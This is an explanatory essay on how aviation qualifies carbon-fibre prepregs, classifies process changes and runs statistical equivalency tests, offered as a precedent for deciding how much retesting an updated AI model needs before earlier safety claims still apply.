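# Process specifications and equivalency testing as a precedent for re-qualifying updated AI models

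## Why do material strength values hold only for a fixed recipe and process?

Carbon-fibre composites are layered materials in which thin, stiff fibres carry most of the load and a hardened resin holds them in place. Aircraft makers use them for wings, fuselages and many smaller parts. To size such a part, an engineer needs to know how much stress it can bear. That strength value comes from tests on material that one supplier made to one recipe and a workshop cured in one particular way. If the supplier or the workshop later changes something, somebody has to decide whether the value still applies. Aviation has a detailed procedure for this, with public specifications, agreed statistics and the acceptance of American and European regulators. AI developers face a similar decision whenever they update a model they have already tested.

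Engineers call the number an allowable: a material strength value that they derive statistically from tests, for use in design. The form that matters most here is the B-basis value, which at least 90% of the material should exceed, stated with 95% confidence. The 90% concerns scatter in the material. The 95% concerns the risk that a limited set of tests happened to come out flattering. In the simplest case, where strengths follow a normal distribution, the calculation is

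$$B = \bar{x} - k\,s$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average strength of the specimens, $s$ is their standard deviation and $k$ depends on how many there are. With ten specimens $k$ is 2.355, and it falls towards 1.282 as the number grows. So if the average is 100 and the standard deviation 5, ten specimens support a B-basis value of about 88, and a very large sample would support nearly 94.

The specimens are coupons, small standard pieces cut from a flat test panel. They come from several batches, or production lots, of the material. Qualification is the full test program that first establishes a material's specification limits and allowables. It usually uses data from three or five batches, according to the operating procedures of the National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP) at Wichita State University (Ng and Tomblin, 2017). After the coupons, aircraft engineers test joints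 and other structural details, then large components, and finally full structures. Allowables come from the coupon tests, and the later tests check whether designs based on them hold up in more realistic shapes and loads.

A B-basis value is therefore a claim about the population of all material that the same recipe and process will produce. The 90% and 95% do not apply to material from a different recipe, even though it may well be stronger, because it lies outside the population that the engineers sampled.

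### From resin to coupon

Hexcel's M91 is a convenient example because NCAMP publishes current specifications for it. M91 is a toughened epoxy that Hexcel combines with carbon fibre and sells as prepreg, which is fibre already impregnated with resin. A part maker lays up the prepreg and cures it.

To make prepreg, the supplier mixes the resin from its components in a set order, spreads it into a film and works the film into the fibres. The effects of time and temperature add up across these steps. Ng and Tomblin (2008), in *Prepreg Process Control Document (PCD) Preparation and Maintenance Guide*, warn that prepreg made at the upper limit of time and temperature in every step may not have acceptable tack, or stickiness, even though each step stayed within tolerance.

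Prepreg leaves the factory with its resin only partly reacted, and the rolls must be kept in a freezer at or below −12°C (10°F) to slow the reaction. John (2026), in *350ºF Autoclave Cure, High Residual Compression Strength Epoxy Prepregs*, gives M91 a storage life of 12 months, which he marks as unverified. Once M91 is out of the freezer, workers have 15 days to lay it on the tool and 42 days in total to start the cure.

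*Fabrication of NMS 191 Qualification, Equivalency, and Acceptance Test Panels* (John, 2025) sets out how a workshop then turns the prepreg into test panels. Workers cut the prepreg into plies and stack them, keeping each ply of tape within 3° of a reference edge (5° for woven fabric). They seal the stack in a vacuum bag and put it in an autoclave (a pressurised oven). For tape, the operator holds the panel at 250°F (121°C) for an hour, raises the pressure to 90 psi, heats the panel at roughly 2°F a minute to 350°F (177°C), holds it there for two hours and lets it cool at a controlled rate. The operator heats woven fabric the same way but raises the pressure to only 35 psi. A laboratory then scans the panel with ultrasound, machines coupons from it and loads them until they break.

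The fibre sets an upper bound on the laminate's strength. How close the finished laminate comes to that bound depends on how straight the fibres lie, how much resin surrounds them, how many voids the pressure has squeezed out and how completely the resin has hardened. The last two depend heavily on the cure. A coupon's breaking load reflects all of these factors together, so one cannot tell from it what each contributed.

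It is also not well known how far the process can vary before the material's properties change. John writes that M91's properties are believed to survive some minor changes in the cure cycle, based on limited historical data and two computer models, but that nobody has thoroughly investigated the cycle's upper and lower limits. The tolerances in the process specification therefore define the conditions under which the data apply, rather than measured limits beyond which the material fails.

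### What each document fixes

Three documents hold the population still.

The **material specification** defines a purchased material and sets the test limits it must meet. For M91 this is NMS 191, which NCAMP revised in January 2026. Under it, only a specific combination of fibre, weaver and resin components, each from a named source, is qualified. John also requires the supplier to measure resin content and fibre weight on every roll, and to cure sample panels from each batch and test five coupons each for tension, compression and short-beam strength (a short bar bent until its layers shear apart).

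Each product has a shorter sheet that gives its numerical limits. The sheet for M91 tape, *350°F Autoclave Cure, High Residual Compression Strength Epoxy Prepregs* (John and Tanoto, 2026), has the same title as its parent specification. Its April 2026 revision changed the limits and added resin-content tolerances of 3% for an individual reading and 2% for the average. A sheet for a different carbon-fibre tape (NCAMP, 2018) requires that in the short-beam test no coupon fall below 7.06 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch) and that five coupons average at least 8.80 ksi. NCAMP calculates such limits from the same qualification data that yield the allowables, which connects a roll delivered this week with strengths that a laboratory measured years ago.

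The **process specification** describes how to lay up and cure the material. For M91 it is NPS 81910, the source of the steps above. NPS 81910 covers only test panels, so a company that makes aircraft parts also needs its own process specification, with rules on matters such as staff qualifications and the layup room.

The **process control document** (PCD) is the supplier's controlled recipe for making the material. It lists the ingredients and their suppliers, identifies important machines by serial number, and gives target values and tolerances for the settings. The supplier keeps it secret. Ng and Tomblin describe reviewers who sign non-disclosure agreements, read the document at the supplier's site and in some cases may not take notes, while the supplier may replace ingredient names with codes. In return, NCAMP staff and customers audit the factory at least every three years, and the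 supplier must be able to reconstruct the PCD from any point in the previous eight years. NCAMP must approve major changes before the supplier makes them, but customers may not all hear of them, because the January 2026 revision of NMS 191 removed a requirement to notify every user of the material.

The PCD is needed even though the supplier tests every batch, because batch tests cover few properties. The batch tests for M91 include three mechanical tests at room temperature, but a designer may rely on strength in hot and damp conditions, or around a bolt hole. A changed ingredient could leave the three tested properties unchanged and worsen one that nobody checks on delivery. Controlling the recipe helps protect properties that would cost too much to measure in every batch.

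### Why metals need less of this

The mill largely settles the strength of aluminium plate before a buyer cuts and drills it to shape, but a buyer of prepreg finishes making the material while making the part. CompositesWorld's *Shared composite material property databases* explains that a new user of a composite has to show that it can reproduce the original properties because layup, bagging and curing, which aluminium parts don't involve, can all affect them.

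Metals and composites differ in degree here, since heat treatment changes metals too. Ng and Tomblin say that the processes that affect metals are well understood and controlled, and that one could not yet assume the same level of standardisation for composites. They give the example of composites cured without an autoclave, some of which may be sensitive to altitude. A workshop in Denver that follows the instructions of a workshop at sea level may therefore need extra tests to show that it gets the same material.

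Regulators share this view. In a policy memorandum for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Acceptance of Composite Specifications and Design Values Developed using the NCAMP Process*, Freisthler (2010) calls the final behaviour of composite structures "extremely dependent" on both materials and production processes. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, likewise warns in its guidance *AMC 20-29 Composite Aircraft Structure* that the behaviour of a given composite may vary greatly with the processing method. These are engineering judgements, and Freisthler gives no figure for his, but they explain why the regulators put the burden of proof on whoever changes the process.

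### From private data to a shared database

For a long time, each aircraft company qualified its own prepregs, kept the data secret and wrote its own specifications, even when another company had already qualified essentially the same material. The FAA often had to oversee each program. A public handbook of composite data existed, but according to Ng and Tomblin, its older data sets lacked the documented history that certification required.

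In 1995 NASA's Advanced General Aviation Transport Experiments program (AGATE) began developing a shared database with the FAA and the editors of the handbook. One company would qualify a material in full, and others would show with a smaller test that they could reproduce it. The program ended in 2001, but makers of small aircraft kept using its process, and by 2008 more than fifty qualification and equivalency programs had used it. NASA set up NCAMP in 2005 to extend the approach to the whole aerospace industry.

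NCAMP also changed the role of regulators, who now supervise the procedures. Under AGATE, the FAA took a direct part in every material qualification. A governing board with members from the FAA, NASA and the US Air Force, Army and Navy oversees the rules, while manufacturers and suppliers sit on advisory boards. Revisions to specifications and data reports generally need at least 75% support in a vote. Authorised inspectors check the test panels, and authorised engineers witness at least some of the tests. Their independence is limited because the panel maker, the laboratory or the program's funder usually pays them, and they may work for the company they check if they belong to a different department.

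The FAA accepted the arrangement in 2010. Under Freisthler's memorandum, NCAMP's material specifications satisfy the FAA's rules on materials as they stand, but the allowables come with conditions. A company that generated the original data may use them. Any other company must buy to the NCAMP specification and show, through a limited test program, that its materials, processes and controls are equivalent to the original ones. EASA's *Composite Materials* (2013), a proposed memorandum, took broadly the same position on an interim basis. The final version was out by January 2014, according to AviationPros' *European Aviation Safety Agency Announces Acceptance of NCAMP Material Certification Process* (2014), a press release from Wichita. EASA accepts the data subject to its normal review of each aircraft project.

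The limited program is an equivalency test, the composites procedure that compares a small new data set with the baseline, meaning the original qualified material and its test data. Typically, the new workshop makes panels from one batch under the same process specification, and a laboratory tests them with the original methods. Ng and Tomblin estimate that using shared data this way often costs about 10% to 15% of a new qualification and allowables program. This is NCAMP's figure for its own service, and they give no breakdown. It is plausible, though, because the comparison needs one batch and qualification needs three or five. Equivalency testing covers only minor changes in ingredients, manufacture or cure, and a significant change to the prepreg requires a full qualification and a separate specification.

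A company that passes must still repeat most of the supplier's batch tests when material arrives, audit the supplier and run further equivalency tests from time to time. It also usually cannot put the allowables straight into its calculations. Designers work with design values, which NCAMP (2025) defines as properties that represent the finished part, with its holes, notches and surface finish and the heat, moisture and fluids it will be exposed to in service. The shared data cover single layers and a limited range of laminates. If a wing skin uses another stacking sequence or must work in conditions outside the original program, the company must supply the additional test data itself, along with the later tests of joints and larger structures.

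The nearest thing an AI model has to the cured material is its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and largely determine how the model responds to an input. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, which changes the weights, sometimes only slightly. An evaluation tests the model's behaviour using a set of tasks or questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Some developers use evaluations to support a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence describes the version tested, but the developer may then fine-tune, patch or retrain it. The developer then needs to know whether a small set of new tests, compared with the original model's results, can show that the earlier safety claims still apply, and when testing must start again from the beginning.

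## How do aircraft engineers decide how much retesting a change needs?

Aircraft engineers classify a change before they test it, and the class largely determines how much testing they do. Correcting a typing error in a recipe needs no tests. A new cure cycle usually needs an equivalency test, and a new type of fibre needs a full qualification. Two sets of American guidance cover this. The FAA wrote one for manufacturers changing the materials or processes in an aircraft it has already certified. A team of industry experts wrote the other, in an FAA-sponsored project, for prepreg suppliers and their customers.

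### Copies and new materials

Appendix 3 of the FAA's advisory circular *Composite Aircraft Structure* (AC 20-107B, 2009) gives the guidance on changes to composite materials and processes for certified aircraft. The circular describes one acceptable way to meet the regulations and is not binding. A manufacturer may need the guidance because a supplier has altered or discontinued a product, or because the manufacturer wants to make its own process more efficient or fix a fault. To follow it, the manufacturer has to identify the parameters that govern performance, choose tests that can measure them and decide what counts as a pass.

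The FAA divides changes into three cases:

- Case A is a change of fibre or resin. It includes a change to the fibre's sizing alone (a thin coating that helps the resin grip), and also changes in the fabric's weave, the weight of fibre per square metre or the resin content.
- Case B keeps the same fibre and resin but changes how the supplier combines them. The supplier might replace a solvent bath with a film of hot resin, move to another machine or license another company to make the prepreg.
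- Case C keeps the same prepreg but changes what happens to it in the workshop, such as the cure cycle, the tooling, the layup method or the conditions in the layup room.

The evidence a manufacturer needs then depends on whether it is copying the old material or introducing a new one. The FAA calls a copy an "identical" material or process, though the manufacturer still has to prove that it is one. This category includes changes in how the supplier combines fibre and resin. Anything else is "alternative", including a change of fibre or resin. Workshop changes can fall into either category, and the FAA leaves engineers to judge how much testing each one needs.

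For an identical material, the manufacturer has to show that the original design values remain valid, with statistical evidence that the key properties come from the same population as before. The models that predict failure and the technical content of the purchasing specification stay the same. The manufacturer may limit testing to coupons and other generic specimens.

An alternative material needs new design values for every relevant property. The manufacturer also has to test pieces that represent details of the actual aircraft, review its failure models and set new purchasing limits. This applies even if the new material is better. The FAA gives the example of second-generation carbon fibres, which may raise tensile strength by more than 20%. If the manufacturer kept the old purchasing limit, a badly made batch of the stronger fibre could fall well below its normal strength and still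 pass.

For both classes of change, the manufacturer compares the structure's performance before and after the change. It must investigate any reduction in the margin of safety, which is the strength beyond what the design requires. More important parts need more testing. The number of batches also depends on the class of change, the source of supply and the property being tested. For a large part there may be only one test article, which is too few for statistics, so engineers judge whether the result is acceptable against the design's ultimate load.

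The FAA is especially strict about changes of fibre or resin. It advises against treating either change as less serious than the other, because some behaviour, such as sensitivity to the concentrated stress around a hole, may depend on the interface between the two. Even a fibre made under licence at another factory and reputed to be an exact copy counts as an alternative "for the time being".

### Why repeating the original tests may not be enough

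The FAA does not accept a changed material solely because it passes the original qualification tests. It warns that a new or modified material can pass the tests in the original specifications and still produce components that miss some of the original engineering requirements.

A specification controls a particular combination of material and process. Engineers chose its tests to cover properties useful for keeping that combination stable, not to prove that a different combination would make a good wing. For example, a new resin might match the old one's strengths in flat coupons but flow less easily during cure. It could then leave voids in the corner of a thick, curved part, which tests on flat panels would not reveal.

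According to the FAA, engineers do not fully understand how processing parameters relate to each other, a changed material may fail differently from the original, and models are sometimes too imprecise to predict failure without test data. The FAA's remedy is to test specimens of increasing complexity, from coupons towards real components.

The same test result can therefore be strong evidence for one change and weak evidence for another. If a supplier moves production to a second machine of the same model, there is good reason to expect the untested properties to stay the same, and a few coupons can check for an unexpected fault. There is much less reason to expect this with a new resin, so most of the uncertainty about the untested properties remains even if the same coupons give matching results.

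### Five levels of change

*Guidelines and Recommended Criteria for the Development of a Material Specification* (Ward, McCarvill and Tomblin, 2007) gives a finer scale. The FAA published it as report DOT/FAA/AR-06/10. It covers carbon-fibre fabric prepregs, and a companion report covers tape. The guidelines are recommendations, not FAA policy, but Ng and Tomblin tell NCAMP's suppliers to use both reports when managing changes.

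| Level | Typical examples | Tests | Notification and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Typing corrections; a raw-material supplier's new company name; another storage site with identical conditions | None | No notification |
| 1 | New backing paper; new packaging; another vendor for an identical raw material | The supplier's own tests, beyond its normal batch tests, on the same or a similar material | Supplier notifies current users, who should approve new backing paper in advance |
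| 2 | New feedstock for a resin or fibre ingredient; a second source of a similar raw material not proven identical; an additional similar machine | Enough to show that the specifications' requirements will not change, preferably with old and new side by side | Supplier notifies current users; those who will receive the revised material approve in advance |
| 3 | New cure cycle; new fibre sizing; new manufacturing site; alternative resin ingredient; shift of less than 2% in resin content | Full equivalency test on at least one batch, plus any other critical property that the change may affect | As for Level 2, and the supplier also gives users a test plan and proposed changes to the specifications |
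| 4 | New resin composition, fibre type, fibre manufacturer or weave; shift of 2% or more in resin content | New qualification | New product designation; existing users are unaffected unless they choose to buy it |

Levels 2, 3 and 4 are all major changes. According to Ward and colleagues, a change is major under US aviation regulations if it alters, or could be expected to alter, the allowables or the acceptance limits.

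The supplier often needs evidence before it can assign a level. A change is Level 1 only if the supplier has already tested it and found no effect on the material. Similarly, a modification to a machine is Level 2 if it doesn't change the prepreg's key characteristics or the key process settings, and Level 3 if it does.

For a Level 3 change, Ward and colleagues recommend the normal batch tests and a wider set that includes tension and compression tests at high temperature, both dry and damp, and tests on coupons with a hole. The supplier compares the results with limits derived from the baseline data. But SAE International's *AMS3960B Advanced Composites Prepreg* (2026), a purchasing specification for carbon-fibre tape, has no such limits for qualification or equivalency. It refers anyone planning either kind of program to its quality assurance section.

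If a Level 3 change fails, the supplier cannot sell the altered prepreg under the existing specification. It can either abandon the change or treat the prepreg as a new material, with a new designation and qualification (Level 4). A change can fail without making the material worse, because Ward and colleagues do not regard two materials as equivalent if their properties have statistically different distributions, even when both meet the same minimum requirements.

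Some changes are Level 4 even if the equivalency results are good. Ward and colleagues briefly explain that such changes could greatly affect the material's properties or how workers make parts from it. The FAA's warning about the original tests helps to complete this argument. An equivalency test measures only some properties, often on one batch, and assumes that the material is otherwise the same. A supplier that has replaced the fibre or the weave can no longer assume this, so agreement on the tested properties is weak evidence about fatigue, impact damage or resistance to solvents. The change may also have practical consequences that no strength test would detect. For instance, a heavier fabric makes a thicker ply, so a part with the same number of plies comes out the wrong size.

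The two schemes do not always agree. The FAA says that changing the sizing alone produces an alternative material, which needs new design values, while Ward and colleagues put the same change in Level 3, where an equivalency test can be enough. The FAA also counts a change in resin content as alternative and gives no threshold. The FAA is more lenient about fibre bundle size. For tape with the same weight of fibre per square metre, it treats a move from 3,000 to 6,000 fibres per bundle as an attempt to copy the old material, while Ward and colleagues class the same move in fabric as a Level 4 change. The difference between tape and fabric may explain this, since thicker bundles alter the geometry of a weave, but it does not explain the disagreement over sizing. A manufacturer with a certified aircraft would therefore be unwise to assume that a Level 3 test will satisfy the FAA when the sizing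 changes.

 

### Who reviews a proposed change

Under NCAMP's procedure, the supplier first describes the change in an Advanced Change Notice or a draft test plan and attaches any data it has. On the notice form, the supplier gives the reason for the change and the recipe's current and proposed wording. The form has signature lines for the supplier's technical, production and quality staff, and NCAMP's staff enter the level of change. Ng and Tomblin are stricter than Ward and colleagues about small changes, because they treat all changes from Level 1 to Level 3 as major and require NCAMP's approval for them.

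NCAMP then holds an online meeting with the supplier and the material's users, and sends the documents to certification agencies such as the FAA. If the existing data are good enough, the group can approve the change without more tests. Otherwise, it discusses which tests to run and how many specimens to use. The supplier carries out the plan, and the group considers the results at a second meeting. The group can turn down a Level 4 change at the first meeting.

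When the subject is unfamiliar, NCAMP may pay an outside expert for an opinion. It usually removes the company names first, so the case looks hypothetical to the expert.

Any user can object at the meeting, but one objection does not block a change. NCAMP aims for full agreement but generally follows the majority, and it does not need every user to take part. A user with an unusual application can make a separate arrangement with the supplier. This may be important because the supplier must keep the properties from the original qualification program unchanged, but may not be responsible for a property that only one customer relies on.

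The supplier can withdraw its request at any time. Once NCAMP has signed the notice, the supplier revises the PCD. Other documents may need revision too, because the controlling documents have to agree with and refer to one another (Tomblin, Lovingfoss and Andrulonis, 2022, *Guidelines for Formulating and Writing Process Control Documents and Process Specifications*). NCAMP (2017) is a similar guide for carbon-fibre makers, covering their PCDs and how to manage changes to them.

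### Three changes, classified

**New backing paper.** Prepreg comes on a paper or film that workers peel off during layup, so the backing never becomes part of the aircraft. The FAA cites a new backing paper as an example of a change that may not affect structural performance and need not be included in a recertification. Ward and colleagues put this change in Level 1.

Under the FAA's *Acceptance Guidance on Material Procurement and Process Specifications* (2003), backing paper is subject to the same control as any other critical raw material. A supplier that changes the paper must show that the new paper transfers no contaminants to the prepreg. Users should approve the paper too, because it could cause problems when they make parts. For an NCAMP material, the supplier also needs a signed change notice. It needs an equivalency test only if its own checks find that the paper affects the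 prepreg, in which case the change no longer fits Level 1.

**New cure cycle.** Suppose a part maker that uses M91 tape wants to shorten the two-hour hold at 350°F to 90 minutes to run more loads through its autoclave. This is a workshop change (Case C), and Ward and colleagues put changes of cure temperature, time or pressure in Level 3. The company would cure panels from at least one batch with the shorter cycle and compare the coupons with the baseline. It would look especially closely at the hot and damp tests, because resin that has not fully hardened tends to soften at a lower temperature.

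The FAA accepts that generic specimens alone may be enough for a minor change of cure cycle. Whether this change is minor depends partly on what is being cured. The middle of a thick part heats up more slowly than a thin test panel, so the shorter hold could leave it less cured than the coupons. An engineer who suspected this would want to test the part itself or specimens cut from it. If the coupons failed the comparison, the company would have to keep the old cycle or establish new values for the new one.

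Suppose a supplier raises the target resin content from 35% to 38% by weight without changing the fibre. Every 100 g of fibre now comes with about 61 g of resin instead of 54 g. With typical densities (1.8 g/cm³ for the fibre and 1.3 g/cm³ for the resin), and if no resin escapes during cure, each ply comes out about 6% thicker and the fibre's share of the volume falls from 57% to 54%. The ply contains as many fibres as before and can carry roughly the same load along them. But strength is load divided by area, so the strength figure drops by nearly 6%.

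The shift exceeds the 2% threshold, so the change is Level 4. It is also a change of material under the FAA's Case A. The supplier needs a new designation and a new qualification for the prepreg, and a manufacturer that wants to use it needs new design values.

Changing the target is different from ordinary scatter around it. Under the 3% tolerance for M91 tape, a single reading that far from the target can be acceptable. Moving the target by the same amount would shift the whole population of readings, which would then scatter around the new value.

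### What the classification depends on

To classify a change correctly, engineers have to know which parameters matter, and they sometimes miss one. Ward and colleagues point out that two resin ingredients can be chemically identical and still have particles of different size or shape, which can significantly affect the mixed resin. A supplier that checked only the chemistry could classify a switch to a new vendor as Level 1 when it needed more testing.

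The scheme also depends on suppliers reporting changes honestly. The supplier learns of a change first and makes the first judgement of its level, while the recipe stays secret from most customers. A higher level costs more and takes longer, so the supplier has a reason to prefer a lower one. If it decides that a change is Level 0, it tells nobody, and an outsider might not see the decision until the next audit, up to three years later.

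Testing can catch some changes that nobody reports or recognises. Besides the routine batch tests, Ward and colleagues recommend a wider set, including hot, damp and open-hole tests, for batches 4 to 15, batch 45, batch 75 and every thirtieth batch after that. An unreported change that only the wider tests can detect could therefore go unnoticed for as many as 29 batches.

The FAA says the recommendations for the five levels are based on "experience and engineering judgment". A supplier needs a new qualification instead of an equivalency test once a shift in resin content passes 2%, although the prepreg doesn't change abruptly at that point. Other boundaries are vaguer. An alternative resin ingredient is Level 3 and a new resin composition is Level 4, but replacing an ingredient could be described as either. A change of fewer than 200 fibres per bundle is Level 3, and the example for Level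 4 is a change of 3,000, so the level for changes between those sizes is unclear.

Engineers need judgement even when they have a full set of test results. Ward and colleagues write that two materials are truly equivalent only if the averages and distributions of every property of interest are essentially identical, and that this almost never happens. Engineers must therefore decide which differences are small enough to accept. They can do this because of their long experience with similar fibres, resins and cure cycles. AI developers would need comparable knowledge of how different kinds of update affect a model before they could safely assign some updates to a low level.

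## How is an equivalency test calculated?

Two sets of coupons never give exactly the same results, even when they come from the same roll of prepreg, so engineers need a rule for deciding whether a new set differs from the baseline by more than ordinary scatter. NCAMP takes its rule from the FAA's *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems; Updated Procedure* (report AR-03/19) and section 8.4.1 of the Composite Materials Handbook. The FAA report updates the method that Tomblin, Ng and Raju set out in *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems* (2001), and MIL-HDBK-17-1F's *Statistical Methods* is an earlier edition of the handbook chapter.

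The engineer assumes that the old and new materials are the same, and drops that assumption only if it would make the new results very unlikely. The cut-off is α (alpha), the probability of rejecting a material that has not changed. For equivalency, engineers set α at 5% for each property.

### One batch, two cures

A metal has two independent stiffness properties and two strengths, according to CompositesWorld's *Material equivalence testing in shared composites databases*. A composite has many more, because its properties depend on the load's direction, whether the load pulls or pushes, and heat and moisture. An equivalency program therefore consists of many separate comparisons, each with its own pass or fail result. Its designers chose to test properties that tend to shift when the fibre, resin, prepreg line, layup or cure changes.

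In the minimum program that Tomblin and colleagues describe, all the coupons come from one batch of prepreg. The workshop cures panels in at least two runs. For each strength, the laboratory typically tests eight coupons, four from each run. For stiffness, it tests only four, two from each run. The laboratory does most of the tests twice, once at room temperature and once at 180°F (82°C) on coupons that have stood in humid air until they stop gaining weight. It also checks the chemistry of the uncured prepreg. Every peak in the original chemical fingerprint must appear in the new one, and an unintended extra peak is grounds for rejection.

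The second cure is meant to capture differences between panels. Tomblin and colleagues give the hot, damp compression strengths of a carbon-fibre fabric as an example. Four coupons from the first cure averaged 49.4 ksi, and five from the second averaged 53.6 ksi. A laboratory that tested only one panel would have missed this difference.

Extra resin thickens a panel and lowers its measured strength, so before comparing results, engineers scale them to a standard ply thickness for properties that depend mainly on the fibres. They must treat the baseline and the new data in the same way. Tomblin and colleagues knew of no good way to scale properties that depend mainly on the resin, such as shear strength. If one of these properties fails the test, the cause may be a difference in fibre content, which engineers should investigate before they blame the material.

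### The strength test

For one property in one test condition, let

- $\bar{x}$ be the mean of the baseline coupons,
- $s$ be their standard deviation,
- $n$ be the number of new coupons, and
- $k_1$ and $k_2$ be factors from published tables, which depend only on $n$ and α. (They are different from the $k$ in the B-basis formula.)

The two limits are

$$W_{\text{mean}} = \bar{x} - k_1 s \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{\text{min}} = \bar{x} - k_2 s$$

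The property fails if the mean of the new coupons is below $W_{\text{mean}}$ or the weakest new coupon is below $W_{\text{min}}$, and there is no upper limit.

Suppose the baseline mean is 100, the standard deviation is 6, and the laboratory has tested eight new coupons. For $n = 8$ and α = 5%, the table gives $k_1 = 0.6790$ and $k_2 = 2.7000$, so

$$W_{\text{mean}} = 100 - 0.6790 \times 6 = 95.9$$

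$$W_{\text{min}} = 100 - 2.7000 \times 6 = 83.8$$

A set that averages 97 with a weakest coupon of 85 passes, but a set that averages 95 fails even if every coupon is above 90. The limit on the mean is much closer to 100 than the limit on the weakest coupon because averaging cancels out much of the scatter. The standard deviation is 6 for single coupons and about 2.1 for the means of sets of eight.

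The reason for a separate limit on the weakest coupon is less obvious. Tomblin and colleagues write that the actual purpose of this test "is not known", although engineers at several companies evidently consider the lowest value an important sign of bad material. They interpret the test as a substitute for a test of scatter. A material with the right average but twice the scatter will tend to produce a very weak coupon. Testing the standard deviation directly would detect excess scatter better, but would usually require about 20 coupons or more.

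The carbon-fibre fabric with the uneven cures had a measured baseline mean of 58.76 ksi and a standard deviation of 4.56 ksi. For a test of nine new coupons, the mean had to be at least 55.84 ksi and the weakest coupon at least 46.26 ksi. The weakest coupon passed at 47.44 ksi, but the mean was 51.76 ksi, so the property failed the test.

### Where the factors come from

NCAMP's reports cite the statistician Mark Vangel for details of the method. One of them, *Solvay (Formerly Advanced Composites Group) MTM45-1/CF0525-36%RW (3K PW AS4 Fabric)* (Clarkson, 2019), cites his 2002 *Technometrics* article, "Lot Acceptance and Compliance Testing Using the Sample Mean and an Extremum". The extremum is the weakest coupon. Both limits apply to the same coupons, so one has to choose two factors that together give a 5% chance of rejecting an unchanged material.

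A simple approach would give each limit half of the 5%. If strengths follow a normal distribution, the mean of eight coupons has a 2.5% chance of falling more than $1.960/\sqrt{8} = 0.693$ standard deviations below the true mean, and the weakest of the eight has the same chance of falling more than 2.73 standard deviations below it. In the example, these factors give limits of 95.8 and 83.6.

Those limits are slightly too loose. A very weak coupon pulls down the average of its set, so some sets fail both tests at once. Adding the two probabilities counts those sets twice, and the limits really reject a little less than 5% of unchanged materials. The published factors correct for this by setting both limits slightly higher. One can check with a normal distribution that $k_1 = 0.6790$ and $k_2 = 2.7000$ each reject an unchanged material 2.74% of the time. Both tests fail together about 0.48%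 of the time, so the total is

$$2.74\% + 2.74\% - 0.48\% = 5.00\%$$

This calculation treats the baseline mean and standard deviation as exact, although they are estimated from a limited number of coupons, often about 20. If the baseline in the example came from 18 coupons, the limit on the mean would wrongly reject about 5.5% of unchanged materials instead of 2.7%, because the baseline mean is uncertain too.

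Differences between batches could matter more. Tomblin and colleagues restrict their criteria to cases where one can assume this variation is insignificant, but MIL-HDBK-17-1F warns that many properties of composites typically vary considerably from batch to batch. All eight new coupons come from one batch, so a slightly weak batch would lower all eight results. If a quarter of the variance in the example came from differences between batches, the limit on the mean would wrongly reject an unchanged material about 12% of the time, even with an exact baseline. Testing more coupons from the same batch would not solve this. The handbook notes that a few measurements from each of many groups provide more independent information than many measurements from each of a few groups.

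The 5% is the share of unchanged materials that the test rejects. Clarkson writes that a rejection has at least a 95% probability of being correct, but that doesn't follow, because the share of rejections that are correct also depends on how many of the materials that companies submit have changed.

### The stiffness test

A part can be too stiff as well as too flexible, because a stiffer piece takes a larger share of the load from its neighbours. Engineers therefore test stiffness in both directions, and they compare only the means. They use a standard two-sample t-test. Let $n_1$, $\bar{x}_1$ and $s_1$ be the number, mean and standard deviation of the new coupons, and $n_2$, $\bar{x}_2$ and $s_2$ those of the baseline. The test assumes that both materials have the same true scatter and estimates it from both sets together:

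$$s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

It then divides the difference between the means by the amount that one would expect from scatter:

$$t_0 = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s_p\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_1}+\dfrac{1}{n_2}}}$$

The property passes if $t_0$ lies between $-t$ and $+t$, where $t$ is the value in a standard table for $n_1+n_2-2$ degrees of freedom with α/2 (2.5%) in each tail.

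Tomblin and colleagues work through an example with the compression stiffness of the same fabric. Six baseline coupons averaged 7.506 Msi (millions of pounds per square inch) and four new ones averaged 7.833 Msi. The combined standard deviation was 0.266, which gives $t_0 = 1.90$. This is below the table value of 2.306 for eight degrees of freedom, so the stiffness passed. With the same standard deviation, any new mean from about 7.11 to 7.90 Msi would have passed.

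Unlike the strength limits, this test allows for the size of the baseline, since $n_2$ appears in the formula. But it becomes very strict when the measurements agree closely, and may then reject a difference too small to matter to a designer. Tomblin and colleagues accept a fixed band of 5% to 7% on either side of the baseline mean if the t-test causes difficulties.

Some properties are harmful only when they are high, such as the volatile content of the prepreg, which evaporates and can leave voids. For these properties, engineers use the same formula but put the whole 5% in the upper tail.

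### The modified coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, so it is 6% in the example. Clarkson explains that the first coupons from a new material usually vary less than the material will over years of production. If engineers used this early scatter without adjusting it, they would set the allowables too high and the equivalency limits so tight that normal production might fail.

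The handbook's remedy is to replace a low CV with a higher one:

$$CV^* = \begin{cases} 6\% & \text{if } CV < 4\% \\ CV/2 + 4\% & \text{if } 4\% \le CV < 8\% \\ CV & \text{if } CV \ge 8\% \end{cases}$$

Engineers multiply $CV^*$ by the mean to get a modified standard deviation and use it in place of $s$. In the example, the coefficient of variation rises from 6% to 7%, and the limits fall from 95.9 to 95.2 for the mean and from 83.8 to 81.1 for the weakest coupon.

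Clarkson allows the looser limits where the allowables are also calculated from the modified figure, which makes those allowables lower. If ten baseline coupons had produced the example's mean and standard deviation, the modification would reduce the B-basis value from 85.9 to 83.5. The company accepts a lower design strength in exchange for giving later batches and workshops more room to vary.

The adjustment can decide whether a property passes. In Clarkson's report, short-beam strength in hot, damp conditions fell by 2.7%, from 6.297 to 6.127 ksi. That failed the ordinary limit of 6.176 ksi, which was based on the baseline CV of 2.8%, but passed the limit of 6.040 ksi based on a CV of 6%. NCAMP records such results as "Pass with Mod CV" so that readers can see which ones depended on the adjustment.

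### Retests and batch acceptance

An unchanged material that goes through many tests will probably fail at least one by chance. If each of 25 independent tests has a 5% chance of failing an unchanged material, the probability of at least one failure is $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%.

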